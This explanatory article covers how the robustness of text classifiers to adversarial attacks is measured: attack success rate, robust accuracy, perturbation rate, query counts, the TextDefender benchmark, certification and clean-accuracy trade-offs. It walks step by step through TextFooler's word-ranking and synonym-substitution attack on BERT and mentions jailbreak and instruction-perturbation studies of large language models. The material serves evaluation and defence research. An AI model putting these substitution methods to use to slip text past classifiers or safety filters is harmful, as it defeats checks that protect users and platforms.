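# Measuring the robustness of text classifiers: attack success rate, robust accuracy, perturbation rate and query counts

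## What an attack on a text classifier does and which numbers it produces

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of categories. According to *TextBugger* (Li, Ji et al., 2018), film and shopping sites use classifiers to separate positive user reviews from negative ones before ranking products, and discussion sites use them to find insults and harassment. Most classifiers in the robustness literature are neural networks trained on labeled examples. Many are versions of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Its base version has about 110 million parameters, which is small by present standards. Such a classifier usually returns a confidence score for every category along with its answer, such as 99% positive and 1% negative.

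An adversarial attack alters a text so that the classifier's answer changes but a human reader's would not. In an example from *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a BERT classifier rates the review "Perfect performance by the actor" as positive with 99% confidence. Replacing "perfect" with "spotless" makes the classifier rate it as negative with 100% confidence.

The idea came from image recognition, where an attack can change pixels so slightly that nobody sees a difference. Any change to a text is visible, so researchers instead require the altered text to look almost the same as the original, as with a typo, or to mean almost the same, as with a synonym. TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* explains these two criteria (NLP is natural language processing). Most of the measurements discussed below concern word substitution attacks, which swap whole words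 for near-synonyms.

To measure robustness, researchers run an attack program against a classifier, called the victim model, on a large number of texts and count the outcomes. The resulting figures depend on both the model and the attack.

### A greedy attack on one film review

TextFooler is the attack that Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* They require two things of an altered text X′ made from an original X:

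F(X′) ≠ F(X) and Sim(X′, X) ≥ ε

Here F is the victim model, Sim is a computed score for similarity in meaning, and ε is the similarity threshold, the lowest score an altered text may have. TextFooler has no access to the model's internals or training data. It can only query the model, and each query sends one text and returns the prediction with its confidence scores.

Take the five-word review again. TextFooler begins by ranking the words. It sends the whole review, then five shortened versions with one word missing from each, and records how far the confidence in the correct category falls:

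importance of word w = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w)

F_Y is the model's confidence in the correct category Y. If deleting a word changes the model's answer, the formula also adds the rise in confidence in the new category, which moves that word further up the list. Suppose confidence in "positive" falls from 99% to 55% without "perfect", to 96% without "performance" and to 98% without "actor". "Perfect" is then first on the list. TextFooler discards "by" and "the" because replacing function words tends to make the sentence ungrammatical.

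Next it collects a candidate set of replacements for "perfect". It looks up the 50 nearest words in a table of word vectors, which are lists of numbers arranged so that synonyms lie close together, and ignores any whose similarity to "perfect" is below 0.7. It also removes candidates that are a different part of speech. It then puts each remaining candidate into the review and uses a second neural network, the Universal Sentence Encoder, to check that the sentence as a whole stays above the similarity threshold. It sends only the candidates that pass these checks to the victim model, using one query for each.

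If any candidate changes the classifier's answer, TextFooler picks the one that keeps the sentence closest in meaning to the original, and stops. If none does, it keeps in the sentence the candidate that leaves the least confidence in the correct category, and moves on to the next word in the ranking. If "spotless" had only reduced the confidence to 70%, the attack would have gone on to "performance" in the sentence "Spotless performance by the actor". It continues until the answer changes or there are no words left to try.

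The attack changed one of the review's five words. If 12 candidate replacements for "perfect" passed the filters, including "spotless", the attack used 18 queries: one for the original, five for the deletions and 12 for the candidates.

The procedure is greedy, meaning that it takes the best step available at each word and never reverses it. It works this way because the search space, the set of all altered texts that the attack's rules permit, is so large. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) puts its size at (T + 1)^W − 1 for a text of W words with T possible replacements each. For five words with 50 replacements each, that is about 345 million altered texts. In the same case, a greedy attack with a word ranking needs at most 250 queries to test replacements, plus a few to rank the words.

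A greedy attack can miss a combination of words that would have made the model misclassify the text, so a failed attack shows only that this search found none. The accuracy that remains after an attack is therefore an upper limit on the accuracy that would remain after the best possible attack under the same rules.

A poor search can make a model look much more robust than it is. In a control experiment, Jin and colleagues removed TextFooler's ranking step and let it pick words at random, while attacking the same classifiers and changing the same share of words. A BERT classifier of short film reviews kept 11.5% accuracy under attack with the ranking and 68.3% without it. On news articles, removing the ranking raised accuracy under attack from 12.5% to 80.8%.

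Many tables list TextFooler alongside two similar attacks, TextBugger and BERT-Attack. TextBugger first looks for the sentences that matter most, and uses both near-synonyms and misspellings, such as a missing letter or a zero in place of an "o". BERT-Attack (Li, Ma and colleagues, *BERT-ATTACK*, 2020) ranks words by masking them and uses a second BERT to propose replacements that fit the surrounding sentence.

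Researchers still use these attacks, although they are old for machine learning. *destroR* (2025), a study of attacks on Bangla-language models, counts TextFooler among the standard baselines. *RTD-Guard* (2026) proposes a way to detect altered texts and tests it against TextFooler and three other word-level attacks.

### Skipped, succeeded, failed

Each text in an attack has one of three outcomes. If the victim model already misclassifies the unaltered text, the program skips it. If the model classifies the text correctly and the attack finds an altered version that changes the model's answer, the attack succeeds. If the attack reaches the end of its word list, or a limit the researchers set, without changing the answer, it fails.

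The documentation for the TextAttack software library describes an attack run on 200 short film reviews. The target model was an LSTM, an older type of neural network, and the attack was DeepWordBug, which misspells words. The model misclassified 43 reviews before the attack. Of the other 157, the attack made the model misclassify 128 and failed on 29.

Three of the standard figures come from these counts. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered texts that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy, which many papers call accuracy under attack or after-attack accuracy, is the share of all tested texts that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. Attack success rate is the share of attacked texts on which the attack produced a wrong answer. The denominator normally excludes skipped texts, though some papers use a different one.

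Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 texts correctly, and the attack flips its prediction on 540 of those and fails on the other 360. The table shows this invented case, chosen for its round numbers, beside the real LSTM run.

| | Real run, 200 reviews | Invented case, 1,000 texts |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped | 43 | 100 |
| Succeeded | 128 | 540 |
| Failed | 29 | 360 |
| Clean accuracy | 157/200 = 78.5% | 900/1,000 = 90% |
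| Robust accuracy | 29/200 = 14.5% | 360/1,000 = 36% |
| Attack success rate | 128/157 = 81.5% | 540/900 = 60% |

Robust accuracy and success rate have different denominators, which is why 36% and 60% do not add up to 100%.

The other two standard figures are the perturbation rate, which is the share of a text's words that the attack changed, and the query count, which is the number of requests it sent to the victim model. Papers report both as averages. In the run on 200 reviews, the attack changed 15.5% of the words and used 32.7 queries on average. The reviews had about 19 words each, so a typical successful attack changed about three words.

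The perturbation rate and query count are measured after an attack. The limits set before it are called the perturbation cap (the most words the attack may change) and the query budget (the most queries it may send).

A program will compute all five figures for any attack. A TextAttack tutorial demonstrates the software with an attack that replaces words only with "banana". The attack succeeded on eight of ten articles against a BERT news classifier, and the software printed an attack success rate of 80%, a robust accuracy of 20%, a perturbation rate of 18.71% and an average of 934 queries for articles of 63 words. The printed table does not show that the altered articles were gibberish. The query count is high for an attack with one candidate per word because the tutorial's search has no ranking step and tests all the remaining words again after every change.

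The figures also have to be read together. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, June 2026) evaluates a new attack with the same quantities that Jin and colleagues reported in 2019: accuracy before and after, percentage of words changed, similarity and number of queries. In the best case, the new attack cut a model's accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8%, while an older attack called BAE cut it to 27.6%. The new attack also changed just under twice as many words as competing attacks, so some of its advantage may come from altering the text more heavily. This would not be visible from the accuracy figures alone.

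### The TextDefender benchmark

A defense is any change to a classifier or its training that is meant to make attacks fail more often. By 2021 there were many, and Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) complained in *Searching for an Effective Defender* that nobody could tell from the published results which worked best. Attack settings were "far from 'standardized'". Papers used different sources of synonyms, allowed different numbers of queries, and set different limits on the percentage of words an attack could change. Most tested their defense against very few attacks. Some also gave the defense the attacker's list of synonyms, which no defender would have in practice.

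Someone comparing defenses across papers may well pick the one tested against the weakest attack, because an attack with a smaller budget, meaning fewer permitted changes or queries, leaves more texts correctly classified even if the defense does nothing. The problem persists, and Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) warn in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* that the robustness of models that score texts for search engines and for AI training "can seem misleadingly strong under weaker budgets".

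To remedy this, Li and colleagues built a benchmark, a common test, and released it with software named TextDefender. They rebuilt eleven defenses on the same base model, BERT, and attacked them all under the same limits. The defenses had no access to the attacker's synonyms. The models had to sort news items from the AG News dataset, averaging 44 words, into four topics, and film reviews from the IMDB dataset, averaging 208 words, into positive and negative. Li and colleagues tried five attacks to settle the limits and kept three for the main comparison: TextFooler, TextBugger and BERT-Attack.

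For each defense they report clean accuracy, robust accuracy, attack success rate and average number of queries. They measured clean accuracy on the whole test set and the other three figures on 1,000 texts drawn from it at random, presumably because attacks are slow. The columns of a single row thus do not all rest on the same texts. The rows for BERT with no defense at all give the starting point:

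| Dataset (clean accuracy) | Attack | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (94.5%) | TextFooler | 19.1% | 79.6% | 317.4 |
| | TextBugger | 23.5% | 75.0% | 320.6 |
| | BERT-Attack | 27.2% | 71.0% | 338.8 |
| IMDB (92.1%) | TextFooler | 10.3% | 88.8% | 488.2 |
| | TextBugger | 5.3% | 94.3% | 438.5 |
| | BERT-Attack | 5.8% | 93.7% | 412.4 |

TextFooler was the most effective attack on the news items and the least effective on the film reviews, so a single attack would have been a poor measure of robustness even under uniform limits.

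The AG News results also differ from those in the original BERT-Attack paper. In 2020, Li, Ma and colleagues reported that a BERT news classifier had 10.6% robust accuracy under BERT-Attack and 12.5% under TextFooler. In the benchmark a year later, the figures were 27.2% for BERT-Attack and 19.1% for TextFooler, so both attacks were weaker and TextFooler was now the stronger of the two. Both papers attacked a BERT model trained on AG News, and each sampled 1,000 texts. But they used different attack limits and different trained copies of the model, and the published figures do not show how much of the gap is due to each.

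The benchmark still has no obvious successor of a different design. Wang and Lin (2025) knew of no more recent benchmark when they extended this one to more datasets, tasks and defenses in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*. They kept TextFooler and TextBugger as attacks, partly because the TextAttack library then had no attacks developed after 2020. Their victim models had between 109 million and 567 million parameters. They reported the same four figures as the 2021 tables and added a fifth, the relative drop in performance under attack.

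## Counting successes and failures: the competing definitions of attack success rate and robust accuracy

The invented run of 1,000 texts in the previous section had an attack success rate of 60%. Some papers would report 54% for the same run and others 64%, because they define the term differently. The definition of robust accuracy, which was 36% in this run, is more settled.

In the formulas below, N is the number of texts tested, K the number skipped, S the number of successful attacks and F the number of failed ones. The invented run has N = 1,000, K = 100, S = 540 and F = 360. The table applies five definitions to these counts. The last two are literal readings of careless wording.

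| What the rate compares | Formula | Invented run |
|---|---|---|
| Successes, out of texts first classified correctly | S / (S + F) | 540/900 = 60% |
| Clean accuracy minus robust accuracy | (S + F)/N − F/N | 90 − 36 = 54 points |
| All wrong answers after the attack, out of all texts | (S + K) / N | 640/1,000 = 64% |
| All wrong answers after the attack, over texts first classified correctly | (S + K) / (S + F) | 640/900 = 71.1% |
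| Successes, over failures | S / F | 540/360 = 150% |

All five assume that the altered text still deserves its original label.

### Dividing by the texts first classified correctly

The first row is the usual definition. Formento, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *SemRoDe*, a paper on training classifiers to resist word substitution, state it in terms of skipped texts, following the TextAttack software:

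robust accuracy = F / N

attack success rate = S / (N − K)

*Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* (Meng, Dong and colleagues, 2021) leaves out skipped texts so that differences in clean accuracy do not distort the comparison between models. Suppose an attack flips 60% of the correct answers of two classifiers, one with 90% clean accuracy and the other with 70%. The usual success rate is 60% for both. Accuracy drops by 54 points for the first and 42 for the second, so the second looks more robust, but only because it had fewer correct answers to lose. The share of wrong answers over all texts is 64% for the first and 72% for the second, which makes the second look less robust.

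The same paper also defines the success rate in two ways. In describing their method, Meng and colleagues define it as the rate of fooling the model "on all test examples". They don't restrict it to correctly classified examples until the section on experiments.

A paper can also compute the rate from two accuracies without counting outcomes. Wang and Wang (2020), in *Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding*, do this:

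attack success rate = (clean accuracy − robust accuracy) / clean accuracy

For the invented run this is (90 − 36)/90 = 60%, as before. Their main table gives only the accuracies, so the reader has to calculate the success rate, which can change which model looks more robust. Under an attack called Textfool (not the same as TextFooler), an undefended neural network lost 14.9 points on IMDB film reviews, from 89.5% to 74.6%. A network of the same type lost 12.8 points on questions from Yahoo Answers, from 73.2% to 60.4%. The film-review model lost more points, but the attack's success rate was 16.6% against that model and 17.5% against the Yahoo Answers model.

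### Points lost, and wrong answers of every origin

*TextDecepter* (Saxena, 2020) introduces an attack that uses only the classifier's final answer, without confidence scores. The paper defines "attack success rate" as the drop in accuracy in percentage points, so the rate can never exceed the model's clean accuracy. One of the victim models classified 79.9% of short film reviews correctly, so an attack that turned every correct answer into a wrong one would score about 80%.

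Saxena reports a success rate above 50% for all the main models. Under the usual definition, the rate would be above about 63% for the film-review model just mentioned and above about 54% for a BERT model with 92.2% clean accuracy on IMDB. Readers who compare Saxena's figures directly with those from a paper that uses the usual definition would therefore underestimate the attack, especially on the models with the lowest clean accuracy.

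The third row of the table errs the other way. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *LimeAttack*, count every wrong answer after the attack and divide by the size of the dataset D:

attack success rate = (number of texts in D with F(A(X)) ≠ Y) / |D|

Here F is the victim model (not the count of failures), A(X) is the altered text and Y is its true label. For the invented run the result is 64%, which is 100% minus robust accuracy. The model gave 100 of the 640 wrong answers before the attack began, so an attack that altered nothing would score 10%.

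The formula agrees with the usual definition if D contains only texts that the model classified correctly before the attack. Zhu and colleagues sampled 1,000 texts for their experiments and do not mention removing the misclassified ones. They probably did, because their introduction describes adversarial examples as altered versions of correctly classified samples, and they ran rival attacks in TextAttack, which skips misclassified texts.

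How to interpret LimeAttack's results depends on whether the sample included texts that the classifier already got wrong. With 100 queries allowed per text, the reported success rate was 37.4% against a BERT classifier of Yahoo questions and 27.8% against one of film reviews from the SST-2 dataset. If the sample contained only correctly classified texts, the Yahoo classifier was clearly more vulnerable. But the two models had clean accuracies of 79.1% and 92.4%, so if the sample was unfiltered, about 20.9 points of the first success rate and 7.6 of the second were errors that the models made without any attack. The usual success rates, which count only correctly classified texts, would then be about 21% and 22%, and the two classifiers would be about equally vulnerable.

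An appendix to the same paper has a column headed "ASR" with values of 1.0, 0.6 and 8.2 for three film-review classifiers. These are most likely mislabelled robust accuracies, because elsewhere in the paper attacks of the same kind succeed on roughly a third to two thirds of such reviews, even under a tight limit on changed words.

### Wordings that leave the denominator open

Many papers define attack success rate in a single phrase. Li and colleagues, in the TextDefender benchmark, divide the number of texts successfully altered by the number of "all texts attempted". It is unclear whether skipped texts count as attempted. The invented run's attack success rate is 54% if they do and 60% if they don't.

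Their results show that the denominator of the success rate excludes skipped texts, which the model misclassifies before any attack. If the denominator were all 1,000 texts, the success rate, the robust accuracy and the share of skipped texts would add up to 100%. For undefended BERT on IMDB under TextFooler, the success rate of 88.8% and the robust accuracy of 10.3% add up to 99.1%. That would leave 0.9% for skipped texts, but the model misclassifies 7.9% of the unaltered test set.

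Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2021), in *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting*, describe the success rate as successful attacks over the "total number of attacks", which is just as vague. They report success rates of 100.0% against an LSTM on 1,000 IMDB reviews. If reviews skipped because the LSTM already misclassified them had counted as failures, the LSTM would have had to classify essentially every review correctly before the attack, which is hard to believe.

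A definition given as a formula can also be wrong. *A Survey on Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2023) gives a formula that divides, for each text, a 1 or 0 for "wrong after the attack" by a 1 or 0 for "right before it", then adds up the results. This divides by zero for every skipped text. Summing the numerators and denominators separately avoids that problem but gives the 71.1% in the table's fourth row, because the numerator still includes the 100 texts that were wrong from the start. The numerator, like the denominator, must count only texts that were classified correctly before the attack.

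The 150% in the last row comes from Lippmann, Spaan and Yang (2024), in *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data*. They describe the rate as the percentage of successful attempts "to failed ones", but they cannot have computed it that way. Their table gives 71.83% for a BERT model whose accuracy fell from 82.38% to 9.80%, while the literal ratio would be above 700%. The usual definition does not explain the figure either, since it would give 88.1%.

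### The identity that links the three rates

With the usual definition, clean accuracy, robust accuracy and success rate are tied together. Two of them follow from the counts:

clean accuracy = (S + F) / N

1 − attack success rate = F / (S + F)

Multiplying the two cancels S + F and leaves F/N, which is robust accuracy:

robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

For the invented run, robust accuracy is 0.90 × (1 − 0.60) = 0.36. In tests by Formento and colleagues, an undefended BERT model had 86.0% clean accuracy on short film reviews, and a synonym attack called PWWS succeeded on 75.35% of the texts it attacked. This gives 0.860 × (1 − 0.7535) = 0.212, which matches the 21.2% robust accuracy they report. Any two of the rates give the third, so a reader can check a table that reports all three.

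This relationship holds only if all three rates are calculated from the same texts, the success rate excludes skipped texts, and robust accuracy counts them as wrong. If a paper also excluded skipped texts from robust accuracy, it would report 360/900 = 40% for the invented run, and its success rate and robust accuracy would always add up to 100%.

The model must also give the same answer each time it receives the same text. Wang and Wang's defense does not ensure this, because it swaps random synonyms into every text before classification, in testing as well as in training. The model can therefore misclassify a text at first and classify it correctly on a second try. Suppose this happened to 20 of the 100 misclassified texts in the invented run, and the evaluation counted them as correct. Robust accuracy would be 38%, and their formula would give (90 − 38)/90 = 57.8%, although the attack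 still flipped 60% of the correct answers.

Work on large language models often uses a different name for the same quantity. *PromptRobust* (2023), the paper behind the PromptBench benchmark, alters the instruction that tells a model what to do with each text and leaves the text itself alone. It introduces the performance drop rate:

performance drop rate = 1 − (performance with the altered instruction / performance with the original one)

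The performance drop rate is relative because baseline performance varies too much between models and datasets for drops in points to be comparable. Meng and colleagues restricted the denominator for the same reason. *Robustness Over Time* (2023), a study of successive versions of language models, defines the rate as the clean score minus the robust score, divided by the clean score. *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions* (2025) divides the number of correct answers under attack by the number without attack and subtracts the result from one. For the invented run, these formulas give (90 − 36)/90 and 1 − 360/900, both 60%. When performance is measured by accuracy, the performance drop rate therefore equals the attack success rate, provided that no text goes from wrong to right.

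An altered instruction may well correct some of the model's wrong answers, because it applies to the whole dataset, including the texts that the model got wrong with the original wording. If the model first answered 900 texts correctly, and the altered instruction spoiled 540 of those answers and repaired 40 wrong ones, 400 answers would be correct and the drop rate would be 55.6%. *PromptRobust* notes that the rate can be negative, which means that the altered instruction helped. The usual success rate cannot fall below zero, because the attack program skips the texts that the model already got wrong.

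The formula can also be used with scores other than accuracy. For jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a chatbot break its rules, *Robustness Over Time* defines the scores as refusal rates, so a drop rate there does not measure misclassified texts.

### When the two rates rank defenses differently

By the identity, a defense can have both the lower success rate and the lower robust accuracy of two, but only if its clean accuracy is lower as well. The TextDefender benchmark contains such a case. Two of its defenses, RanMASK and SAFER, classify many randomly altered copies of each text and combine the results. This is how they did against BERT-Attack on IMDB. The last column is what the identity implies about the 1,000 reviews in the attack sample:

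| Defense | Clean accuracy, whole test set | Attack success rate | Robust accuracy | Implied clean accuracy, attack sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 92.3% | 58.4% | 36.0% | 86.5% |
| SAFER | 91.5% | 58.8% | 38.5% | 93.4% |

RanMASK has the lower attack success rate, but SAFER has the higher robust accuracy. RanMASK must have classified about 865 of the sampled reviews correctly before the attack, and BERT-Attack flipped 505 of them. SAFER must have classified about 934 correctly, of which 549 were flipped. SAFER lost a slightly larger share of its correct answers but still had 25 more than RanMASK after the attack.

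Gaps of 0.4 and 2.5 points on 1,000 texts could easily be chance, so neither shows which defense is better. RanMASK's implied clean accuracy is also oddly low. It is almost six points below the figure for the whole test set, while a random sample of 1,000 would rarely be off by more than two.

Formento and colleagues report another example, in which the figures fit the identity exactly. They compared two training methods, InfoBERT and DSRM, on short film reviews attacked with TextFooler. InfoBERT had the lower attack success rate (76.27% against 77.17%), but DSRM had the higher robust accuracy (20.0% against 19.6%) because its clean accuracy was 87.6%, compared with 82.6% for InfoBERT.

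Robust accuracy is more useful to someone who has to rely on the classifier's answers under attack, because it counts all errors, while the attack success rate counts only those the attack caused. Both can make a poor model look good. If a program answers "positive" to every review, attacks on it have a success rate of zero, because changing the words never changes its answer. On IMDB, where half the reviews are positive, its robust accuracy would be 50%, higher than the 45.3% reached by the best defense in the benchmark's IMDB results.

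### Certified accuracy as a lower bound

Worst-case accuracy is the share of texts that a model would classify correctly under every permitted alteration. Robust accuracy measured with an attack is only an upper bound on it. Certification tries to prove, for each text, that no permitted alteration changes the model's answer. Certified accuracy is the share of texts that the model classifies correctly and for which the proof succeeds, so it is a lower bound on worst-case accuracy.

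*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) starts from a declared set of permitted substitutes for each word. For each coordinate of a word's vector, the method finds the lowest and highest values among the word and its substitutes. From these ranges it computes the lowest and highest value that each number in the network's first layer could take, then does the same for each later layer through to the output. The final range covers every combination of substitutions. If even the worst value in that range corresponds to a correct answer, the text is certified.

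The ranges can be wider than necessary. Suppose two numbers in one layer, a and b, depend on the same word, and the next layer computes a − b. If a lies between 1 and 3 and b lies between 0 and 2, the method gives a range from −1 to 3. But if b is always 1 less than a, the result is always 1. If a negative result meant a wrong answer, the text would fail certification even though no substitution could change the classification. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower bound on worst-case accuracy. Jia and colleagues found that the bounds become much tighter if the model is trained to reduce the worst value.

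*Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports no usable result for this method on BERT, because the ranges widen exponentially with the network's depth. The paper proposes a different way to certify and reports certified accuracy of 76.45% on IMDB.

Together, the two kinds of measurement can give lower and upper bounds on worst-case accuracy. If a proof covered 250 of the texts in the invented run, worst-case accuracy would be between 25% and 36%, with 110 texts undecided.

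The bracket is valid only if the attack and the proof use the same permitted substitutions. A certificate does not cover an attacker who uses a different thesaurus, so a model with 76% certified accuracy on IMDB can have much lower robust accuracy under TextFooler. According to Li and colleagues, every certified defense they knew of except RanMASK assumed that the defender knew how the attacker chose synonyms. When they tested SAFER on news articles, its robust accuracy under TextFooler was 46.6% with the attacker's synonym set and 31.8% with a different one.

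### Combining several attacks text by text

Running more than one attack can lower the upper bound on robust accuracy, but only if the results are combined for each text. Suppose two attacks each leave 40% of 1,000 texts correctly classified. If both fail on the same 400 texts, the joint robust accuracy is 40%. If the first fails on texts 1 to 400 and the second on texts 401 to 800, at least one attack succeeds on every text, and the joint robust accuracy is zero. The two separate figures of 40% are therefore consistent with any joint robust accuracy from zero to 40%.

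The range is sometimes narrower. Let a and b be the robust accuracies under two attacks on the same texts, and c the clean accuracy. Then:

max(0, a + b − c) ≤ joint robust accuracy ≤ min(a, b)

The lower limit follows because the texts that survive each attack all come from those the model first classified correctly. If the two groups of survivors together outnumber those texts, they must overlap. Formento and colleagues trained a model based on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, that had 89.4% clean accuracy on film reviews. Its accuracy was 53.2% under PWWS, 57.8% under BERT-Attack, 55.4% under TextFooler and 43.2% under TextBugger. If the attacks used the same reviews, its joint robust accuracy was between 21.6% and 53.2% for PWWS and BERT-Attack, and between 0 and 43.2% for all four attacks.

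Averaging robust accuracy over several attacks does not give joint robust accuracy, the share of examples a model classifies correctly under every attack. On IMDB, RanMASK's robust accuracy was 22.0% under TextFooler, 18.0% under TextBugger and 36.0% under BERT-Attack. The average is 25.3%, but the joint figure cannot exceed 18.0%. SAFER's robust accuracy was between 38.5% and 40.0% under each of the three attacks, so its joint figure cannot exceed 38.5%. Under BERT-Attack alone, the two defenses looked nearly equal, at most 4 percentage points apart.

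To get the joint figure, researchers need to record the outcome for every text and count a text as robust only if every attack on it failed. They can save computing time by running each new attack only on the texts that survived the earlier ones.

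## Reporting accuracy on unaltered text and using it to check a table

A good robustness score means little without clean accuracy. A classifier that labels every film review positive beats every defense in TextDefender's IMDB table on both success rate and robust accuracy. It would probably score well on query count too, because Li and colleagues treat a high count as a sign of robustness, and an attack that never succeeds keeps querying until it runs out of words or budget. Clean accuracy is the only one of the benchmark's four figures on which this classifier does badly, with 50% against 92.1% for BERT with no defense.

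*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) uses the same always-positive classifier in a toy problem. This classifier has the lowest possible error under attack but gets half of the unaltered inputs wrong. The classifier that makes no mistakes on unaltered inputs has a large error under attack.

Real defenses can move part of the way toward this extreme, because many of them discard detail that an attacker could exploit but that the classifier may also need. *Robust Encodings* (2020) describes the extreme case for a defense that reduces the effect of typos by converting each sentence into a code before classification. If every sentence gets the same code, no typo can change it, but the classifier can't tell sentences apart.

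RanMASK hides randomly chosen words in each copy of a text before classifying it, and the user sets the share of words to hide. In tests on AG News reported in *MaskPure* (2024), RanMASK's accuracy fell from 96.2% with 40% of the words hidden to 91.1% with 90% hidden, while the number of word changes it could certify for more than half of the texts rose from one to five. A paper therefore has to report clean accuracy and robustness at the same setting.

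### Losses and gains in published tables

In the TextDefender benchmark, undefended BERT had a clean accuracy of 94.5% on AG News and 92.1% on IMDB. RanMASK lowered clean accuracy on AG News to 91.7%, and ASCC, which trains the model on mixtures of a word's vector and its synonyms' vectors, lowered it on IMDB to 87.8%. Both defenses roughly doubled robust accuracy under TextFooler, RanMASK from 19.1% to 37.9% and ASCC from 10.3% to 19.4%.

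Whether such a loss is worth accepting depends on how common attacks are. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defenses, advises researchers to always report clean accuracy, and warns that any decrease may be unacceptable where attacks are rare and errors under attack are cheap. If a share q of incoming texts comes from attackers, then:

overall accuracy = (1 − q) × clean accuracy + q × robust accuracy

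With the figures above, RanMASK gives more correct answers than undefended BERT only if more than about 13% of the news items come from attackers using TextFooler. For ASCC on film reviews, the break-even point is about 32%. Both percentages assume that all errors are equally serious.

Some papers describe larger losses in mild terms. *CERT-ED* (2024) says that its defense, which deletes random words, sacrifices "a small amount of clean accuracy". On the IMDB reviews used for the attacks, accuracy fell from 94.8% to 87.9%, so the error rate more than doubled.

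More recently, Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, trained models to respond smoothly to changes in word vectors. They write in the abstract that clean accuracy "remains competitive". They tested two types of network. The clean accuracy of the convolutional network (CNN) fell from 89.7% to 79.4% on IMDB and from 72.6% to 63.3% on Yahoo Answers, while the LSTM lost only 0.7 points on IMDB but 8.3 on Yahoo Answers. In a section headed "Clean Accuracy versus Robust Accuracy", they vary the strength of the defense but report only accuracy under attack.

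Other defenses raise clean accuracy. FreeLB++, which Li and colleagues propose alongside their benchmark, repeatedly shifts the word vectors during training in the direction that most increases the model's error, and trains the model on the result. Clean accuracy rose from 94.5% to 95.1% on AG News and from 92.1% to 93.2% on IMDB, while robust accuracy on IMDB under TextFooler rose from 10.3% to 45.3%. Clean accuracy was highest with five shifts per training step and robust accuracy with 30, so both improved together up to a point, after which further gains in robustness came with lower clean accuracy.

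*Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) presents GBM, an earlier relative of S-GBT. Its main table includes the undefended model, so readers can work out how GBM changes clean accuracy. On IMDB, clean accuracy rose by 0.5 points with both the CNN and the LSTM. On Yahoo Answers, it rose by 0.2 points with the CNN and fell by 1.7 with the LSTM. Because these results are mixed, researchers should measure the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness for each model and dataset rather than assume it or rule it out.

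Gains in clean accuracy seem to be rarer for images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 184 robust classifiers with undefended models of the same or a closely related design. Only two had higher clean accuracy than their undefended counterparts.

### Choosing the baseline, the unit and the texts

According to Bunzel, papers on robust image models almost never quantify the accuracy gap to an undefended model, and the size of that gap depends heavily on which undefended model is used. Across four test settings, the average loss was between 3.5 and 17.5 points against a model of matching design, and between 7.7 and 29.5 points against the best model on record. The first comparison comes closer to measuring the loss caused by the defense, because the second also includes the loss from using an older or smaller network.

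The natural baseline for a defended text classifier is the same base model without the defense. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023) reports 92.62% clean accuracy on IMDB for a RoBERTa model with ASCC. That is 0.48 points above undefended BERT in the same table but 0.61 points below undefended RoBERTa, so ASCC lowered accuracy here.

The baseline also has to come from the same experiment. Three papers tested ASCC on BERT with IMDB. Accuracy fell by 4.3 points in the benchmark, 3.7 in *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations*, and 11.1 (from 92.4% to 81.3%) in *Robust Textual Embedding against Word-level Adversarial Attacks* (2022).

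Reprinted figures can also differ from the original. The 2025 paper on GBM lists ten of the benchmark's defenses on IMDB, and eight of the rows match the benchmark to within half a point. The paper gives SAFER 93.5% clean and 9.5% robust accuracy, but the benchmark gives 91.5% and 39.5%. It also lists RanMASK's clean accuracy as 93.2% instead of 92.3%. A reader of the later table would conclude that SAFER raised BERT's clean accuracy and did not improve its robustness, while the benchmark shows almost the reverse.

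A paper can state the loss in percentage points, as a share of the original accuracy, or as a rise in the number of errors. The table shows all three for the losses described above.

| Defense and dataset | Clean accuracy, undefended | Clean accuracy, defended | Points lost | Relative drop | Increase in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK, AG News | 94.5% | 91.7% | 2.8 | 3.0% | 51% |
| ASCC, IMDB | 92.1% | 87.8% | 4.3 | 4.7% | 54% |
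| CERT-ED, IMDB | 94.8% | 87.9% | 6.9 | 7.3% | 133% |
| S-GBT (CNN), IMDB | 89.7% | 79.4% | 10.3 | 11.5% | 100% |
| S-GBT (CNN), Yahoo Answers | 72.6% | 63.3% | 9.3 | 12.8% | 34% |

S-GBT lost more points on IMDB than on Yahoo Answers, but its relative drop was larger on Yahoo Answers. CERT-ED had the largest relative increase in errors, although S-GBT lost more points on both datasets. A phrase like "a 10% drop" is therefore ambiguous. If a paper prints both accuracies, readers can calculate whichever measure they need.

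Clean accuracy can be measured on the full test set or only on the attacked sample. The full test set gives a more precise estimate, since IMDB has 25,000 test reviews and most papers attack only 1,000. But robust accuracy and success rate describe the attacked sample, so the clean accuracy reported with them should come from that sample too. *CERT-ED* reports clean accuracy on both. On the full IMDB test set, the defense lowered accuracy from 93.47% to 88.26%, a loss of 5.2 points, compared with 6.9 on the attacked sample. The choice of texts may not explain the whole difference, because the defense used only 100 random copies of each text in the attack tests to save time.

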